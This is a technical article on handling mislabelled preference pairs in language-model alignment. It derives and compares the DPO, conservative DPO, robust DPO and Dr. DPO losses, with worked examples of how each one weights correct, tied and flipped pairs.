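# Global sample reweighting against noisy preference data in LLM alignment

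## Preference pairs, wrong labels and the weight each pair receives

Global sample reweighting is a family of methods for training language models on preference data that contains wrong labels. Preference data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labeled to show which response is better. Developers use it late in training, in a step called alignment, to make a model that already writes fluently give answers people want. Some labels mark the worse response as better, and others record an arbitrary choice between two responses of about equal merit. Ordinary training treats all of these labels as correct. A global method limits the damage by applying one weighting rule, with the same form and constants, to every pair in the dataset.

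Global reweighting applies a single rule to all preference pairs, so nobody has to find the wrong labels first. But the rule may reduce the weight of correctly labeled pairs. Whether it does depends partly on which pairs are mislabeled and partly on how much each pair influences the model before reweighting.

### Where the pairs come from

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled as preferred (chosen) and the other as rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which developers fine-tune a model on example answers, sample two responses to each prompt from it, and ask an annotator which is better. Many teams would rather reuse a public dataset than pay for new labels, so the responses may come from a different model than the one being trained.

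Annotators compare responses because comparing seems easier than scoring. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites controlled experiments in which comparisons put a lower cognitive burden on people than absolute ratings did. The paper also lists annotators that aren't people, namely reward models, which are networks trained to score responses, and AI systems that judge responses against written principles.

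To control quality, some developers evaluate their annotators and promote the best, such as those with high agreement, to "super raters", according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). But agreement is hard to reach in preference labeling. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which obtained its labels through Scale AI, reports that its questions had no unambiguous right answer, especially when the two outputs were similar. The outputs were often similar because both came from the same model.

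*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) distinguishes two ways a preference label can go wrong. An annotator can prefer the inferior response, which produces a flipped pair, where the worse response is labelled as the better one. An interface can also force a choice between equally good responses, which produces a near tie, where either label carries little information.

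### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons, a training method needs some account of how quality turns into labels. Nearly all the work on this subject uses the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden quality score r(x, y), called its reward, and that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

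where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference in reward matters. A difference of 0 gives a coin toss, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

When the rewards differ by 1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 27 labels in 100 will favour the worse response, even if no annotator misclicks or misreads anything. Researchers disagree about whether to call those labels noise. Gao and colleagues count a label as noisy whenever it contradicts the higher reward, and one of their simulated annotators is a Bradley-Terry annotator with an adjustable amount of randomness. Luo and colleagues assume instead that the Bradley-Terry model first generates a label, which may then be reversed. A dataset of pairs one point apart, labelled with no reversals, would have a noise rate of 27% under Gao and colleagues'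 definition and zero under Luo and colleagues'. The noise rate ε in the correction formulas is the probability of a reversal, so a developer needs to check which definition a published rate uses before plugging it in.

### From the model to the DPO loss

The older way to train a language model on preferences is to fit a reward model to the labels, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high reward. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, starts from the same objective but needs no separate reward model. The objective is to maximise expected reward minus β times the divergence from a frozen reference model π_ref, usually the model before preference training. A larger β penalises divergence more strongly.

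That problem has an exact solution. The best model π* multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r(x, y)/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. Writing π_θ for the model in training, y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, the difference that remains is the margin:

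s = β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)].

The margin measures how strongly the model, relative to its reference, favours the chosen response over the rejected one. Suppose β = 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 20 and lowered that of the rejected response by 10. Then s = 0.1 × (20 + 10) = 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model σ(s) is the probability that the language model assigns to the label, and DPO minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs:

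loss = −log σ(s).

### The weight already inside DPO

Nothing in this loss looks like a weight. One appears on taking the derivative. Since σ′(s) = σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), and 1 − σ(s) = σ(−s),

d/ds [−log σ(s)] = −σ′(s)/σ(s) = −σ(−s).

By the chain rule, the gradient of a pair's loss with respect to the model's parameters is

−β · σ(−s) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)].

A training step moves against this gradient. The bracket gives the direction, which is to make the chosen response likelier and the rejected one less likely. The factor β is the same for every pair. What varies is σ(−s), the update coefficient, which sets how hard the pair pulls. (The derivation in the appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* prints the margin inside this factor with its sign reversed. The formula in the main text is the right one.)

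The coefficient approaches 0 when the model ranks the preferred response far above the rejected one, and 1 when it ranks the preferred response far below. So plain DPO already weights pairs, giving the most weight to those the model ranks opposite to their labels. At the start of training, the model is identical to its reference, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a coefficient of 0.5. The coefficients diverge as the model learns.

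Rafailov and colleagues presented this weighting as an advantage. In their experiments, a version without the coefficient could make the language model degenerate. The weighting makes sense on clean data, because the model can still learn from a pair it gets wrong. But Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ROPO* that when the model disagrees with a label because the label is wrong, the coefficient grows when it should shrink, which amplifies the error.

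Four invented pairs make this concrete.

- The easy correct pair: the prompt asks for a summary of an article, the chosen response summarises it, and the rejected one wanders off the topic. The model has learned to favour the summary, with s = 3.
- The near tie: two birthday poems of about the same quality. The model is indifferent, so s = 0. (A model can also lean strongly towards one of two equally good responses; this is the simplest case.)
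- The hard correct pair: the chosen response is a short, correct proof and the rejected one is a long, confident proof with a mistake in it. The label is right, but the model still favours the long proof, so s = −2.
- The flipped pair: again a short correct proof against a long faulty one, but here the annotator fell for the long one. The model favours the correct proof and so disagrees with the label, again with s = −2.

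| Pair | Margin s | Probability given to the label, σ(s) | Loss, −log σ(s) | Update coefficient, σ(−s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy correct pair | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Near tie | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Hard correct pair | −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| Flipped pair | −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

The flipped pair receives more than eighteen times the weight of the easy correct pair, and it moves the model away from the correct proof. Even the near tie, whose label was arbitrary, receives about ten times the weight of the easy pair.

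The last two rows show a hard correct pair, the most useful of the four, and a flipped pair, the most harmful. They have the same margin, and therefore the same loss and coefficient. Any function f that takes only the margin returns f(−2) for both, however elaborate or carefully tuned it is. If it halves the flipped pair's influence, it also halves the hard pair's. Such a rule can still help on balance if flipped pairs outnumber hard ones at low margins or do more damage there, but whether they do depends on the dataset and the state of the model and cannot be determined from the formula alone.

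### How many labels are wrong

The ranges 19 to 37% and 20 to 40% recur in papers on noisy preferences. Their sources show that neither range directly measures wrong labels and that the two are not separate findings, although *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on weighting the training data of reward models, cites them as if they were.

Gao and colleagues report that 19 to 37% of crowd workers' preferences are noisy, citing *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Zheng and colleagues had 58 people compare answers from six chatbots to 80 two-turn questions, and computed how often two people picked at random gave the same verdict on the same question. On the first turn, they agreed 81% of the time if only clear preferences counted and 63% if ties counted too. The corresponding disagreement rates are 19% and 37%, which is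 almost certainly where the range comes from. The annotators were mostly graduate students, not crowd workers, and Zheng and colleagues describe them as more skilled than the average crowd worker. Their votes were used to evaluate chatbots, not to train them.

Disagreement between annotators is a poor measure of error. If two annotators each make mistakes independently at a rate e, exactly one of them is wrong with probability 2e(1 − e), and they disagree. Setting this equal to 19% gives an error rate of about 11%. If both tend to be misled by the same feature, such as a longer answer, they can be wrong together, and the disagreement rate understates the error. The 37% figure is an even poorer measure because it includes cases where one person declared a tie and the other picked a side, and neither has necessarily reversed a preference. When Zheng and colleagues showed people a contrary judgment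 from GPT-4, those people were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases, which hints at how much of the disagreement was due to carelessness.

The wider range, 20 to 40%, comes from Gao and colleagues, who compiled it from earlier work. Their list has one entry for human annotators, the 19 to 37% just described. The other entries are for machine annotators, and run from 15% to a little over 41% for AI judges and from about 21% to 37% for reward models. The entry for AI judges on the 80 chatbot questions is 15 to 34%, which matches how often GPT-4 disagreed with the human annotators (it agreed with them 85% of the time when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included). The entry therefore measures GPT-4's disagreement with human votes on which the humans themselves disagreed. Liang and colleagues later repeat 20 to 40% as the level of noise that many studies have observed, whether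 the annotators are humans or language models.

Other attempts give similar figures and have similar limits. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) took the majority of the first three human annotations as the correct answer for each of 500 items, then checked a fourth annotator against it. The fourth annotator agreed 62.7% of the time and GPT-3.5-Turbo 60.5%, with "equal" as one of the three permitted answers. This design is better than comparing two individuals, though a majority of three can still be wrong.

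*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audits the labels in the test portion of HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences over assistant dialogues. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the labels and found 18.4% wrong among randomly drawn pairs, against 31.5% among pairs that an automatic method had flagged as suspicious. The 18.4% figure is the closest thing here to a base rate for wrong labels in a real preference dataset, but it depends on which model judges them. When the audit added two more language models, any two of the three agreed on only 60 to 68% of pairs, mainly because they differed in how readily they called a label wrong. Gemini confirmed 191 errors in the audit, and all three models confirmed 38.

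Between a tenth and a third of labels in typical datasets seem to be wrong or arbitrary, and there is currently no good way to tell how many are wrong and how many are arbitrary. This uncertainty matters in practice because additional noise does more harm when the noise rate is already high. Gao and colleagues trained a small model with DPO on summaries and dialogues, using a larger reward model as the ground truth so that they could set the noise rate themselves. They measured win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained model's response beat that of the model they had started from. Ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Later papers often quote only the larger drop. Even at 45% noise, training still helped more than it hurt.

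### What "global" means

A developer who accepts that perhaps a fifth of the labels are wrong, but cannot tell which, can apply one rule to all the labels in two ways.

One approach is to correct every loss with the same constant. Conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) do this using an estimate of ε that the developer supplies. The other approach is to pass every loss through the same function and use the result as a weight. Distributionally Robustifying DPO (Dr. DPO) does this with a function that gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. The easy correct pair therefore gets a larger weight than the flipped pair, even though the same rule applies to both and nobody has inspected either.

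The double meaning explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. *PORT* (2026), which proposes weights for single tokens within a response, describes Dr. DPO as assigning weights to individual pairs. Luo and colleagues classify Dr. DPO as a global correction, along with cDPO and rDPO, and write that all three treat every comparison alike. Both descriptions are defensible, since *PORT* describes the weights and Luo and colleagues describe the rule that produces them.

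One quick test of whether a method is global in either sense is whether it could ever treat the hard correct pair and the flipped pair differently, since both have s = −2. Plain DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO always treat them the same. Per-pair weights can separate them because they draw on evidence about the individual pair or its annotator that the margin does not contain. Filtered DPO is a simple example. As *PORT* describes it, a separately trained reward model scores both responses, and the pair is dropped if the chosen response does not lead by enough. If the reward model recognises a correct proof, the filter will keep the hard pair and discard the flipped one, but if it scores long answers too highly, the filter will do the reverse.

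## The view that one noise rate can correct the whole dataset

A filter that inspects pairs one at a time works only as well as it can judge each pair. A developer without a reliable way to judge them may still know roughly what fraction of the labels are wrong. If every label were equally likely to be wrong, that fraction would be enough to cancel the errors' effect on average. The correction would work however poorly the model ranked responses, which matters early in training.

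Both cDPO and rDPO assume one noise rate for the whole dataset. The cDPO loss limits how confident the model can become in any label, and the rDPO loss makes the effect of flipped labels cancel out in expectation. For the same noise rate, the two losses move the update coefficient in opposite directions.

### Flips as pure chance

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses the standard random noise model, in which each Bradley-Terry label is flipped with the same probability ε, below one half, regardless of the prompt, the responses or the annotator. Occasional misclicks produce roughly this kind of noise, but an annotator's bias toward long answers does not, because it makes the probability of a flip depend on the responses.

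Suppose that 90% of people prefer response A to response B, and that each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.2. The share of recorded labels favouring A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. In general, this noise multiplies any share's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε, here 0.6, without moving the share past one half. With unlimited labels, even plain DPO would therefore rank A above B, but it would underestimate how strongly people prefer A.

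### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed cDPO in a 2023 note, *A note on DPO with noisy preferences and relationship to IPO*. It applies label smoothing, a standard technique for training classifiers, which replaces a hard label with a soft one. Instead of treating the chosen response as better with certainty, training aims for a probability of 1 − ε that it is better and ε that it is worse. If ℓ(s) = −log σ(s) is the ordinary DPO loss at margin s, the cDPO loss is

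(1 − ε) ℓ(s) + ε ℓ(−s).

The second term is the loss the pair would have if its label were the other way round. The update coefficient is minus the derivative with respect to s. Since ℓ(s) has derivative −σ(−s) and ℓ(−s) has derivative σ(s), the coefficient is

(1 − ε) σ(−s) − ε σ(s) = σ(−s) − ε [σ(−s) + σ(s)] = σ(−s) − ε,

because σ(−s) and σ(s) add up to 1.

This coefficient reaches zero when σ(−s) = ε, or equivalently σ(s) = 1 − ε. At ε = 0.2, that happens at a margin of log 4, about 1.39. Above that margin the coefficient is negative, so training reduces the margin. Plain DPO has no such stopping point, because its coefficient shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. cDPO therefore discourages the model from becoming nearly certain of any label, which limits how thoroughly it can memorise the flipped ones.

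*Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) analyses label smoothing as a trade-off between bias and variance in the gradient. With no smoothing, a pair's gradient is right on average over the labels people might give, but it varies with the label they actually gave. With smoothing of 0.5, the gradient is the same for either label, so it has no variance but carries no information about the preference. Values in between make the gradient vary less but bias it somewhat.

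Huang and colleagues also derive the preference probability that a model trained on the smoothed loss converges to with unlimited data. For the example above, their formula gives 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644. The true preference for A was 90%, noise reduced it to 74% in the labels, and cDPO reduces it again to about 64% in the model, because smoothing in effect applies the noise a second time. The model still prefers A, but less strongly than the labels warrant.

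### Robust DPO

To remove the bias, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues change a sign in the cDPO loss and rescale the result. The rDPO loss is

[(1 − ε) ℓ(s) − ε ℓ(−s)] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why this works, take a pair whose margin is s when its label is correct. There are two cases.

- With probability 1 − ε the label survives, and the rDPO loss is [(1 − ε) ℓ(s) − ε ℓ(−s)] / (1 − 2ε).
- With probability ε the label comes out reversed. The margin changes sign, and the rDPO loss is [(1 − ε) ℓ(−s) − ε ℓ(s)] / (1 − 2ε).

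Multiply each loss by its probability and add. The terms in ℓ(−s) are −ε(1 − ε) ℓ(−s) from the first case and +ε(1 − ε) ℓ(−s) from the second, so they cancel. The terms in ℓ(s) add up to

[(1 − ε)² − ε²] ℓ(s) / (1 − 2ε) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(s) / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(s).

The rDPO loss, averaged over possible label flips, equals the plain DPO loss on the correct label. At s = 3 and ε = 0.2, for example, the rDPO loss is −0.95 if the label is left correct and 4.05 if it is flipped. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these average to 0.05, the clean DPO loss of the easy correct pair. With unlimited labels, rDPO therefore recovers the true 90% preference for A, since (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9.

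The derivation does not depend on the shape of ℓ. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the same construction works for other preference losses, such as the hinge and squared losses, and for training a separate reward model. They also extend it to rankings of more than two responses.

The update coefficient follows as before:

[(1 − ε) σ(−s) + ε σ(s)] / (1 − 2ε) = σ(−s) + ε / (1 − 2ε).

### What the corrections do to the four pairs

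At ε = 0.2, cDPO subtracts 0.2 from every coefficient and rDPO adds 0.33.

| Pair | Margin s | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy correct pair | 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |
| Near tie | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Hard correct pair | −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| Flipped pair | −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 |

Both corrections shift every pair by the same amount, so neither singles out suspect pairs. The rDPO column may look counterproductive, because the flipped pair pulls harder in the wrong direction than it did under plain DPO. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues say that their updates are more aggressive whether the label is right or wrong, in the right direction in the first case and the wrong direction in the second.

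The benefit appears only when the updates from different pairs are combined. Suppose 100 pairs are so alike that the model gives them all the same margin, 3 in favour of the better response, but 20 have flipped labels and so a recorded margin of −3. Under rDPO, each of the 80 correct pairs pushes the margin up with a coefficient of 0.38, and each of the 20 flipped pairs pushes it down with 1.29. The net push is (80 × 0.38 − 20 × 1.29) / 100, or about 0.05 per pair, which is what DPO would give on clean labels. Under plain DPO, the coefficients are 0.05 for correct pairs and 0.95 for flipped ones, so the net push is −0.15 per pair, which lowers the margin even though four in five labels favour the better response.

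rDPO therefore changes the balance between pairs. The flipped pair in the table has more than eighteen times the weight of the easy correct pair under DPO but only about three times under rDPO. The agreeing majority of pairs keeps enough weight to override the flipped ones.

A constant shift isn't the only correction compatible with a single noise rate. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO as an upper bound on a more literal loss, the negative log-probability of the noisy label:

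−log [(1 − ε) σ(s) + ε σ(−s)].

At ε = 0.2, this loss gives the four pairs coefficients of 0.04, 0.30, 0.23 and 0.23, and would give a pair with a margin of −6 less than 0.01. It reduces the weight of pairs whose labels strongly contradict the model's ranking, because a flipped label becomes the more likely explanation. The paper sets the loss aside as biased, since its expected value differs from that of the clean loss. But given unlimited labels and the correct ε, minimizing it recovers the 90% preference, just as rDPO does. Unlike rDPO, it makes a label's weight depend on the model's current ranking.

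### The price of the correction

Robust DPO divides by 1 − 2ε to scale the usable signal back up to full strength, but this also scales up the random fluctuations in the sample. Out of 100 labels with a noise rate of ε, 100(1 − ε) are right and 100ε are wrong. The usable signal is the surplus of right labels over wrong ones, which is 100(1 − 2ε). That surplus is 60 labels at ε = 0.2, 20 at ε = 0.4, and zero at ε = 0.5.

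Ray Chowdhury and colleagues make this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the learned parameters is at most of order

1 / [γβ(1 − 2ε)] × √[(d + log(1/δ)) / n],

where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of pairs, and γ is a constant discussed below. If the model that generated the responses covers the relevant features well, the shortfall in reward relative to the best possible model obeys a bound of the same form. Because the error shrinks with the square root of n, offsetting a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε) takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs.

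| Noise rate ε | Factor in the error bound | Pairs needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 5 | 25 times |

These are ratios between upper bounds, so they indicate how the difficulty grows, not how many pairs a given project needs. The paper's error bound also shrinks to zero with more data only under the simplifying assumption that the policy is log-linear. Training such a policy adjusts weights on fixed features, roughly like training only the last layer of a network. For general neural networks, the bound contains a term that does not vanish however much data there is.

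The bound is very sensitive to the constant γ, the smallest slope the logistic function can have over the margins the model is allowed to reach. If margins can't exceed 3, γ is about 0.045 and multiplies the bound by 22. If they can reach 10, it multiplies the bound by about 22,000, which is far larger than any plausible effect of noise. The theorem is therefore good evidence for how the error scales with ε, but it doesn't give a good estimate of the error's actual size.

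Theorists still find the constant-rate model useful. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) uses it as one of two noise models to analyse how performance on new data worsens as ε rises, across a broad family of preference losses. In that analysis, the decline also depends on the structure of the data and the course of training.

### Margins that grow without limit

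The unbiasedness proof averages over two versions of the same pair, one with its label intact and one with it reversed. A real dataset usually contains only one of them. The consequence is easiest to see after rewriting the two losses with the identity ℓ(−s) = ℓ(s) + s:

cDPO loss = ℓ(s) + εs

rDPO loss = ℓ(s) − [ε / (1 − 2ε)] s.

cDPO penalizes large margins, while the rDPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The ordinary loss ℓ(s) is never negative, but the rDPO loss on a single pair has no lower bound. At ε = 0.2, it is about −1 at a margin of 3, −3.3 at a margin of 10 and −10 at a margin of 30. The update coefficient never falls below 0.33, so training keeps pushing the margin up however large it already is.

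A model flexible enough to fit each pair separately could therefore keep lowering its training loss by increasing every margin, including those of the flipped pairs. Plain DPO can also memorise flipped labels, but the loss falls by less and less as the margin grows. Under rDPO, only similar pairs with the opposite label can hold a margin down, as the 20 flipped pairs do in the group of 100 above. If a flipped pair has no similar pairs in the dataset, nothing stops the model from increasing its margin.

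The rDPO loss also varies widely around its mean. For a pair with a true margin of 3 at ε = 0.2, the loss averages 0.05 but has a standard deviation of 2. It would take around 1,700 such pairs to bring the standard error of their average loss down to the size of the mean itself. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues bound the variance, but only by assuming that the model's outputs are bounded, which rules out runaway margins.

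In practice, training usually stops long before margins become extreme. A preference run may make only one or a few passes over the data, with a small learning rate. Because all pairs share the same parameters, raising one pair's margin also affects similar pairs, which restores some of the averaging that the proof relies on. These limits come from the training setup, not the loss, so a developer who trains for longer or on a small dataset has less protection against extreme margins.

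### The original experiments

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on two tasks, with models that are now several generations old.

The first task was to continue a film review from the IMDb dataset so that it came out positive. The researchers took the first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each review as a prompt and sampled four continuations from a GPT-2 Large model that they had fine-tuned on film reviews. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. For training, they used 10,000 pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which excluded near-ties. They flipped each label with probability 0.4, then trained for 1,000 steps with 16 pairs per step.

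With clean labels, DPO reached a mean reward of 0.99. With 40% of the labels flipped, DPO reached 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and rDPO 0.99. The standard deviation for DPO with flipped labels was 0.32, about as expected if 12% of its reviews scored close to zero and the rest close to one. The noise seems to have made a minority of the reviews clearly negative rather than making all of them slightly less positive.

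The second task used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues. Nobody knew the noise rate, so the researchers tried rDPO with ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and found that 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. They then trained cDPO with the same value. They scored each model by how often a judge preferred its response to the dataset's chosen response, and reported the improvement over the model before preference training. The judge was Llama-2-13B-Chat for the GPT-2 Large models and GPT-4 for the Llama-2-7B models.

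| Loss | IMDb, 40% flipped: mean reward | HH-RLHF, GPT-2 Large: improvement (%) | HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7B: improvement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 22.20 | 45.78 |
| cDPO | 0.83 | 18.34 | 39.16 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 24.32 | 51.20 |

In the IMDb experiment, the researchers flipped every label with the same probability, so the result confirms that the correction works when its assumption holds. The test is also lenient because the reward measured only positive sentiment. A method that pushed the model harder towards positive reviews would score well even if the reviews became repetitive or odd.

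The dialogue results are closer to real use but are weaker evidence. rDPO improves on DPO by about 2 points for the small model and 5 for the larger one, but the results have no error bars and ε was chosen to favor rDPO. Since rDPO also raises every coefficient, the gain could come from larger updates as well as from better handling of noise.

Conservative DPO did worse than plain DPO in all three columns. The researchers read this as confirming their analysis of its coefficient, but smoothing helped in their reinforcement learning experiments. They used each loss to train a reward model on the flipped IMDb labels, then optimised the language model against that reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The mean reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with the smoothed loss and 0.94 with the robust loss. The DPO results therefore do not show that smoothing fails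 in general.

### What has to be true

The guarantee for rDPO rests on four conditions.

The noise rate is below one half. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it most of them are wrong.

**The noise is symmetric.** A true preference for A must turn into a label for B as often as the reverse. If annotators mistakenly reward long answers more often than short ones, the errors add up in one direction instead of cancelling.

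If some kinds of pairs have flipped labels more often than others, a constant noise rate ε corrects some kinds too much and others too little.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that the developer knows the noise rate ε, but recommend tuning it by cross-validation in practice. Huang and colleagues observe that developers often set the smoothing constant by rule of thumb. A value of 0.1 worked best on HH-RLHF, but Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 18% of that dataset's labels wrong, so tuning may not reveal the actual share of wrong labels.

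TRL, a library for training language models, makes the choice look simpler than it is because developers enter ε for both cDPO and rDPO through the same setting, label_smoothing, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the library's guide to DPO, describes the setting as the probability of a flip and lists rDPO as the "robust" loss, with permitted values from 0 up to but not including 0.5. A developer who enters 0.2 will subtract 0.2 from every coefficient under cDPO but add 0.33 under rDPO.

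For rDPO, overestimating ε is more dangerous than underestimating it. In the earlier example of responses A and B, where the true preference for A is 90%, a real noise rate of 0.1 means the labels favour A 82% of the time. A developer who sets ε = 0.2 is then training towards (0.82 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 1.03, a probability above 1. No margin can reach that target, so the margin keeps growing even with unlimited data. If the real rate is 0.2 and the developer sets ε = 0.1, the target is (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.8, which is below the true 90% but closer to it than the 74% that plain DPO would learn.

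## The view that high-loss pairs should count for less

Nobody knows the true noise rate of a real dataset, and setting ε too high can make rDPO's margins grow without bound. A developer can avoid estimating the rate by using the model's own ranking to weight each pair. A pair has a high loss when its label contradicts that ranking. If the model already ranks responses fairly well, many high-loss pairs will be mislabelled, so it makes sense to give them less weight. However, correctly labelled pairs that the model has not yet learned also lose weight.

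The main method built on this idea is Dr. DPO, which *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) derives from a branch of optimisation that deals with uncertain data.

### Pointwise and pairwise noise

Wu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bad data. Pointwise noise is poor text, such as a film review full of irrelevant chatter. Pairwise noise is a wrong ranking, as in a flipped pair.

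They argue that plain DPO can already cope with pointwise noise, meaning poor-quality text, through the constant β. Fine-tuning the reference model on such text makes it worse. DPO then searches for a better model near that reference, and a smaller β allows a wider search, so β should be smaller when the reference is worse. They give the best β as √(V/2η), where V is the variance of the reward over the reference model's responses and η is the divergence allowed. In a film-review experiment where all the fine-tuning text came from an untuned GPT-2 Large, β = 0.01 did better than β = 0.1. On the HH-RLHF dialogues, the best β fell as they mixed more rejected responses into the fine-tuning data.

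With 40% of the labels flipped, DPO performed much worse than it did on clean labels, even at a lower β. Dr. DPO adds a second constant, β′, to deal with flipped pairs.

### The loss and its weight

The Dr. DPO loss is

−β′ log E[exp(log σ(s) / β′)] = −β′ log E[σ(s)^(1/β′)],

where E is the average over pairs. Plain DPO takes the logarithm of each label's probability and averages the logarithms. Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 averages the probabilities first and then takes one logarithm.

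The order matters most for labels to which the model gives very low probability. Under DPO, a label with a probability of one in a thousand adds 6.9 to the total loss, and a label with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8, so raising the second probability to the level of the first reduces the loss by 6.9. In an average of probabilities, both are practically zero, so the same change has almost no effect.

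Differentiating the loss with respect to one pair's margin, and using σ′(s)/σ(s) = σ(−s), gives the update coefficient:

[σ(s)^(1/β′) / E[σ(s)^(1/β′)]] × σ(−s).

The first factor is the new weight, which averages 1 over the pairs and falls as the loss rises. The second is the ordinary DPO coefficient. When β′ is very large, every weight is close to 1 and the method reduces to DPO. When β′ is small, the weight concentrates on pairs that the model already ranks the same way as their labels. Wu and colleagues recommend β′ = 1 as a default, and describe 0.5 as a conservative setting and 2 as one that tolerates more risk.

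At β′ = 1, the coefficient before normalisation is σ(s)σ(−s). The average of σ(s) over the four invented pairs is 0.42, so dividing each pair's coefficient by 0.42 gives its normalised value in a batch of only those four pairs.

| Pair | Margin s | DPO | Dr. DPO before normalisation | Dr. DPO after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy correct pair | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Near tie | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
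| Hard correct pair | −2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Flipped pair | −2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The flipped pair now has a little over twice the pull of the easy pair, compared with more than eighteen times under DPO. The hard pair, which has the same margin as the flipped pair, loses just as much pull. The near tie has the most pull, and its share of the batch's total rises from about a fifth to about a half, although its label was arbitrary. In general, pull is strongest for pairs with a margin of −log β′. Raising β′ to 2 moves that peak to −0.69, which restores some pull to the hard and flipped pairs.

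### How the labels become a vote

Wu and colleagues do not work out what preference a model would learn under their loss with unlimited data, but the calculation is short. Suppose that a share q of the labels for one comparison favour response A, and that the model is flexible enough to choose its probability p for A without affecting any other comparison. Minimising the Dr. DPO loss means maximising the average of σ(s)^(1/β′), to which this comparison contributes

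q p^(1/β′) + (1 − q)(1 − p)^(1/β′).

If β′ is greater than 1, setting the derivative to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = [q/(1 − q)]^(β′/(β′ − 1)).

The model's odds are the observed odds raised to a power greater than 1, so Dr. DPO exaggerates whatever preference the labels show. The power is 2 at β′ = 2 and grows without limit as β′ approaches 1.

At β′ = 1, the contribution is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), which is a straight line in p. The line is highest at p = 1 if q is above one half and at p = 0 if q is below, so the model ends up preferring the response with more labels. This happens because the coefficient σ(s)σ(−s) is the same for s and −s, so a label for A and a label for B have equally strong and opposite effects on the same comparison, whichever response the model currently favours.

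| Share of labels favouring A | DPO | rDPO, ε = 0.2 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 52% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 67% | 69% | 100% |
| 74% | 74% | 90% | 89% | 100% |

The bottom row is the earlier example, where flipping one label in five turned a true preference of 90% into 74%. Dr. DPO with β′ = 2 comes close to the true figure by luck. If the labels had been clean and favoured A 90% of the time, it would have settled at 99%.

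Values of β′ below 1 also push the model to one extreme or the other, but which one can depend on where the model starts. With β′ = 0.5 and 74% of labels for A, a model that starts by giving A less than a 26% chance will end up certain of B. A model that starts at its reference has a margin of 0, so it gives A a 50% chance at first and ends up certain of A, the majority choice.

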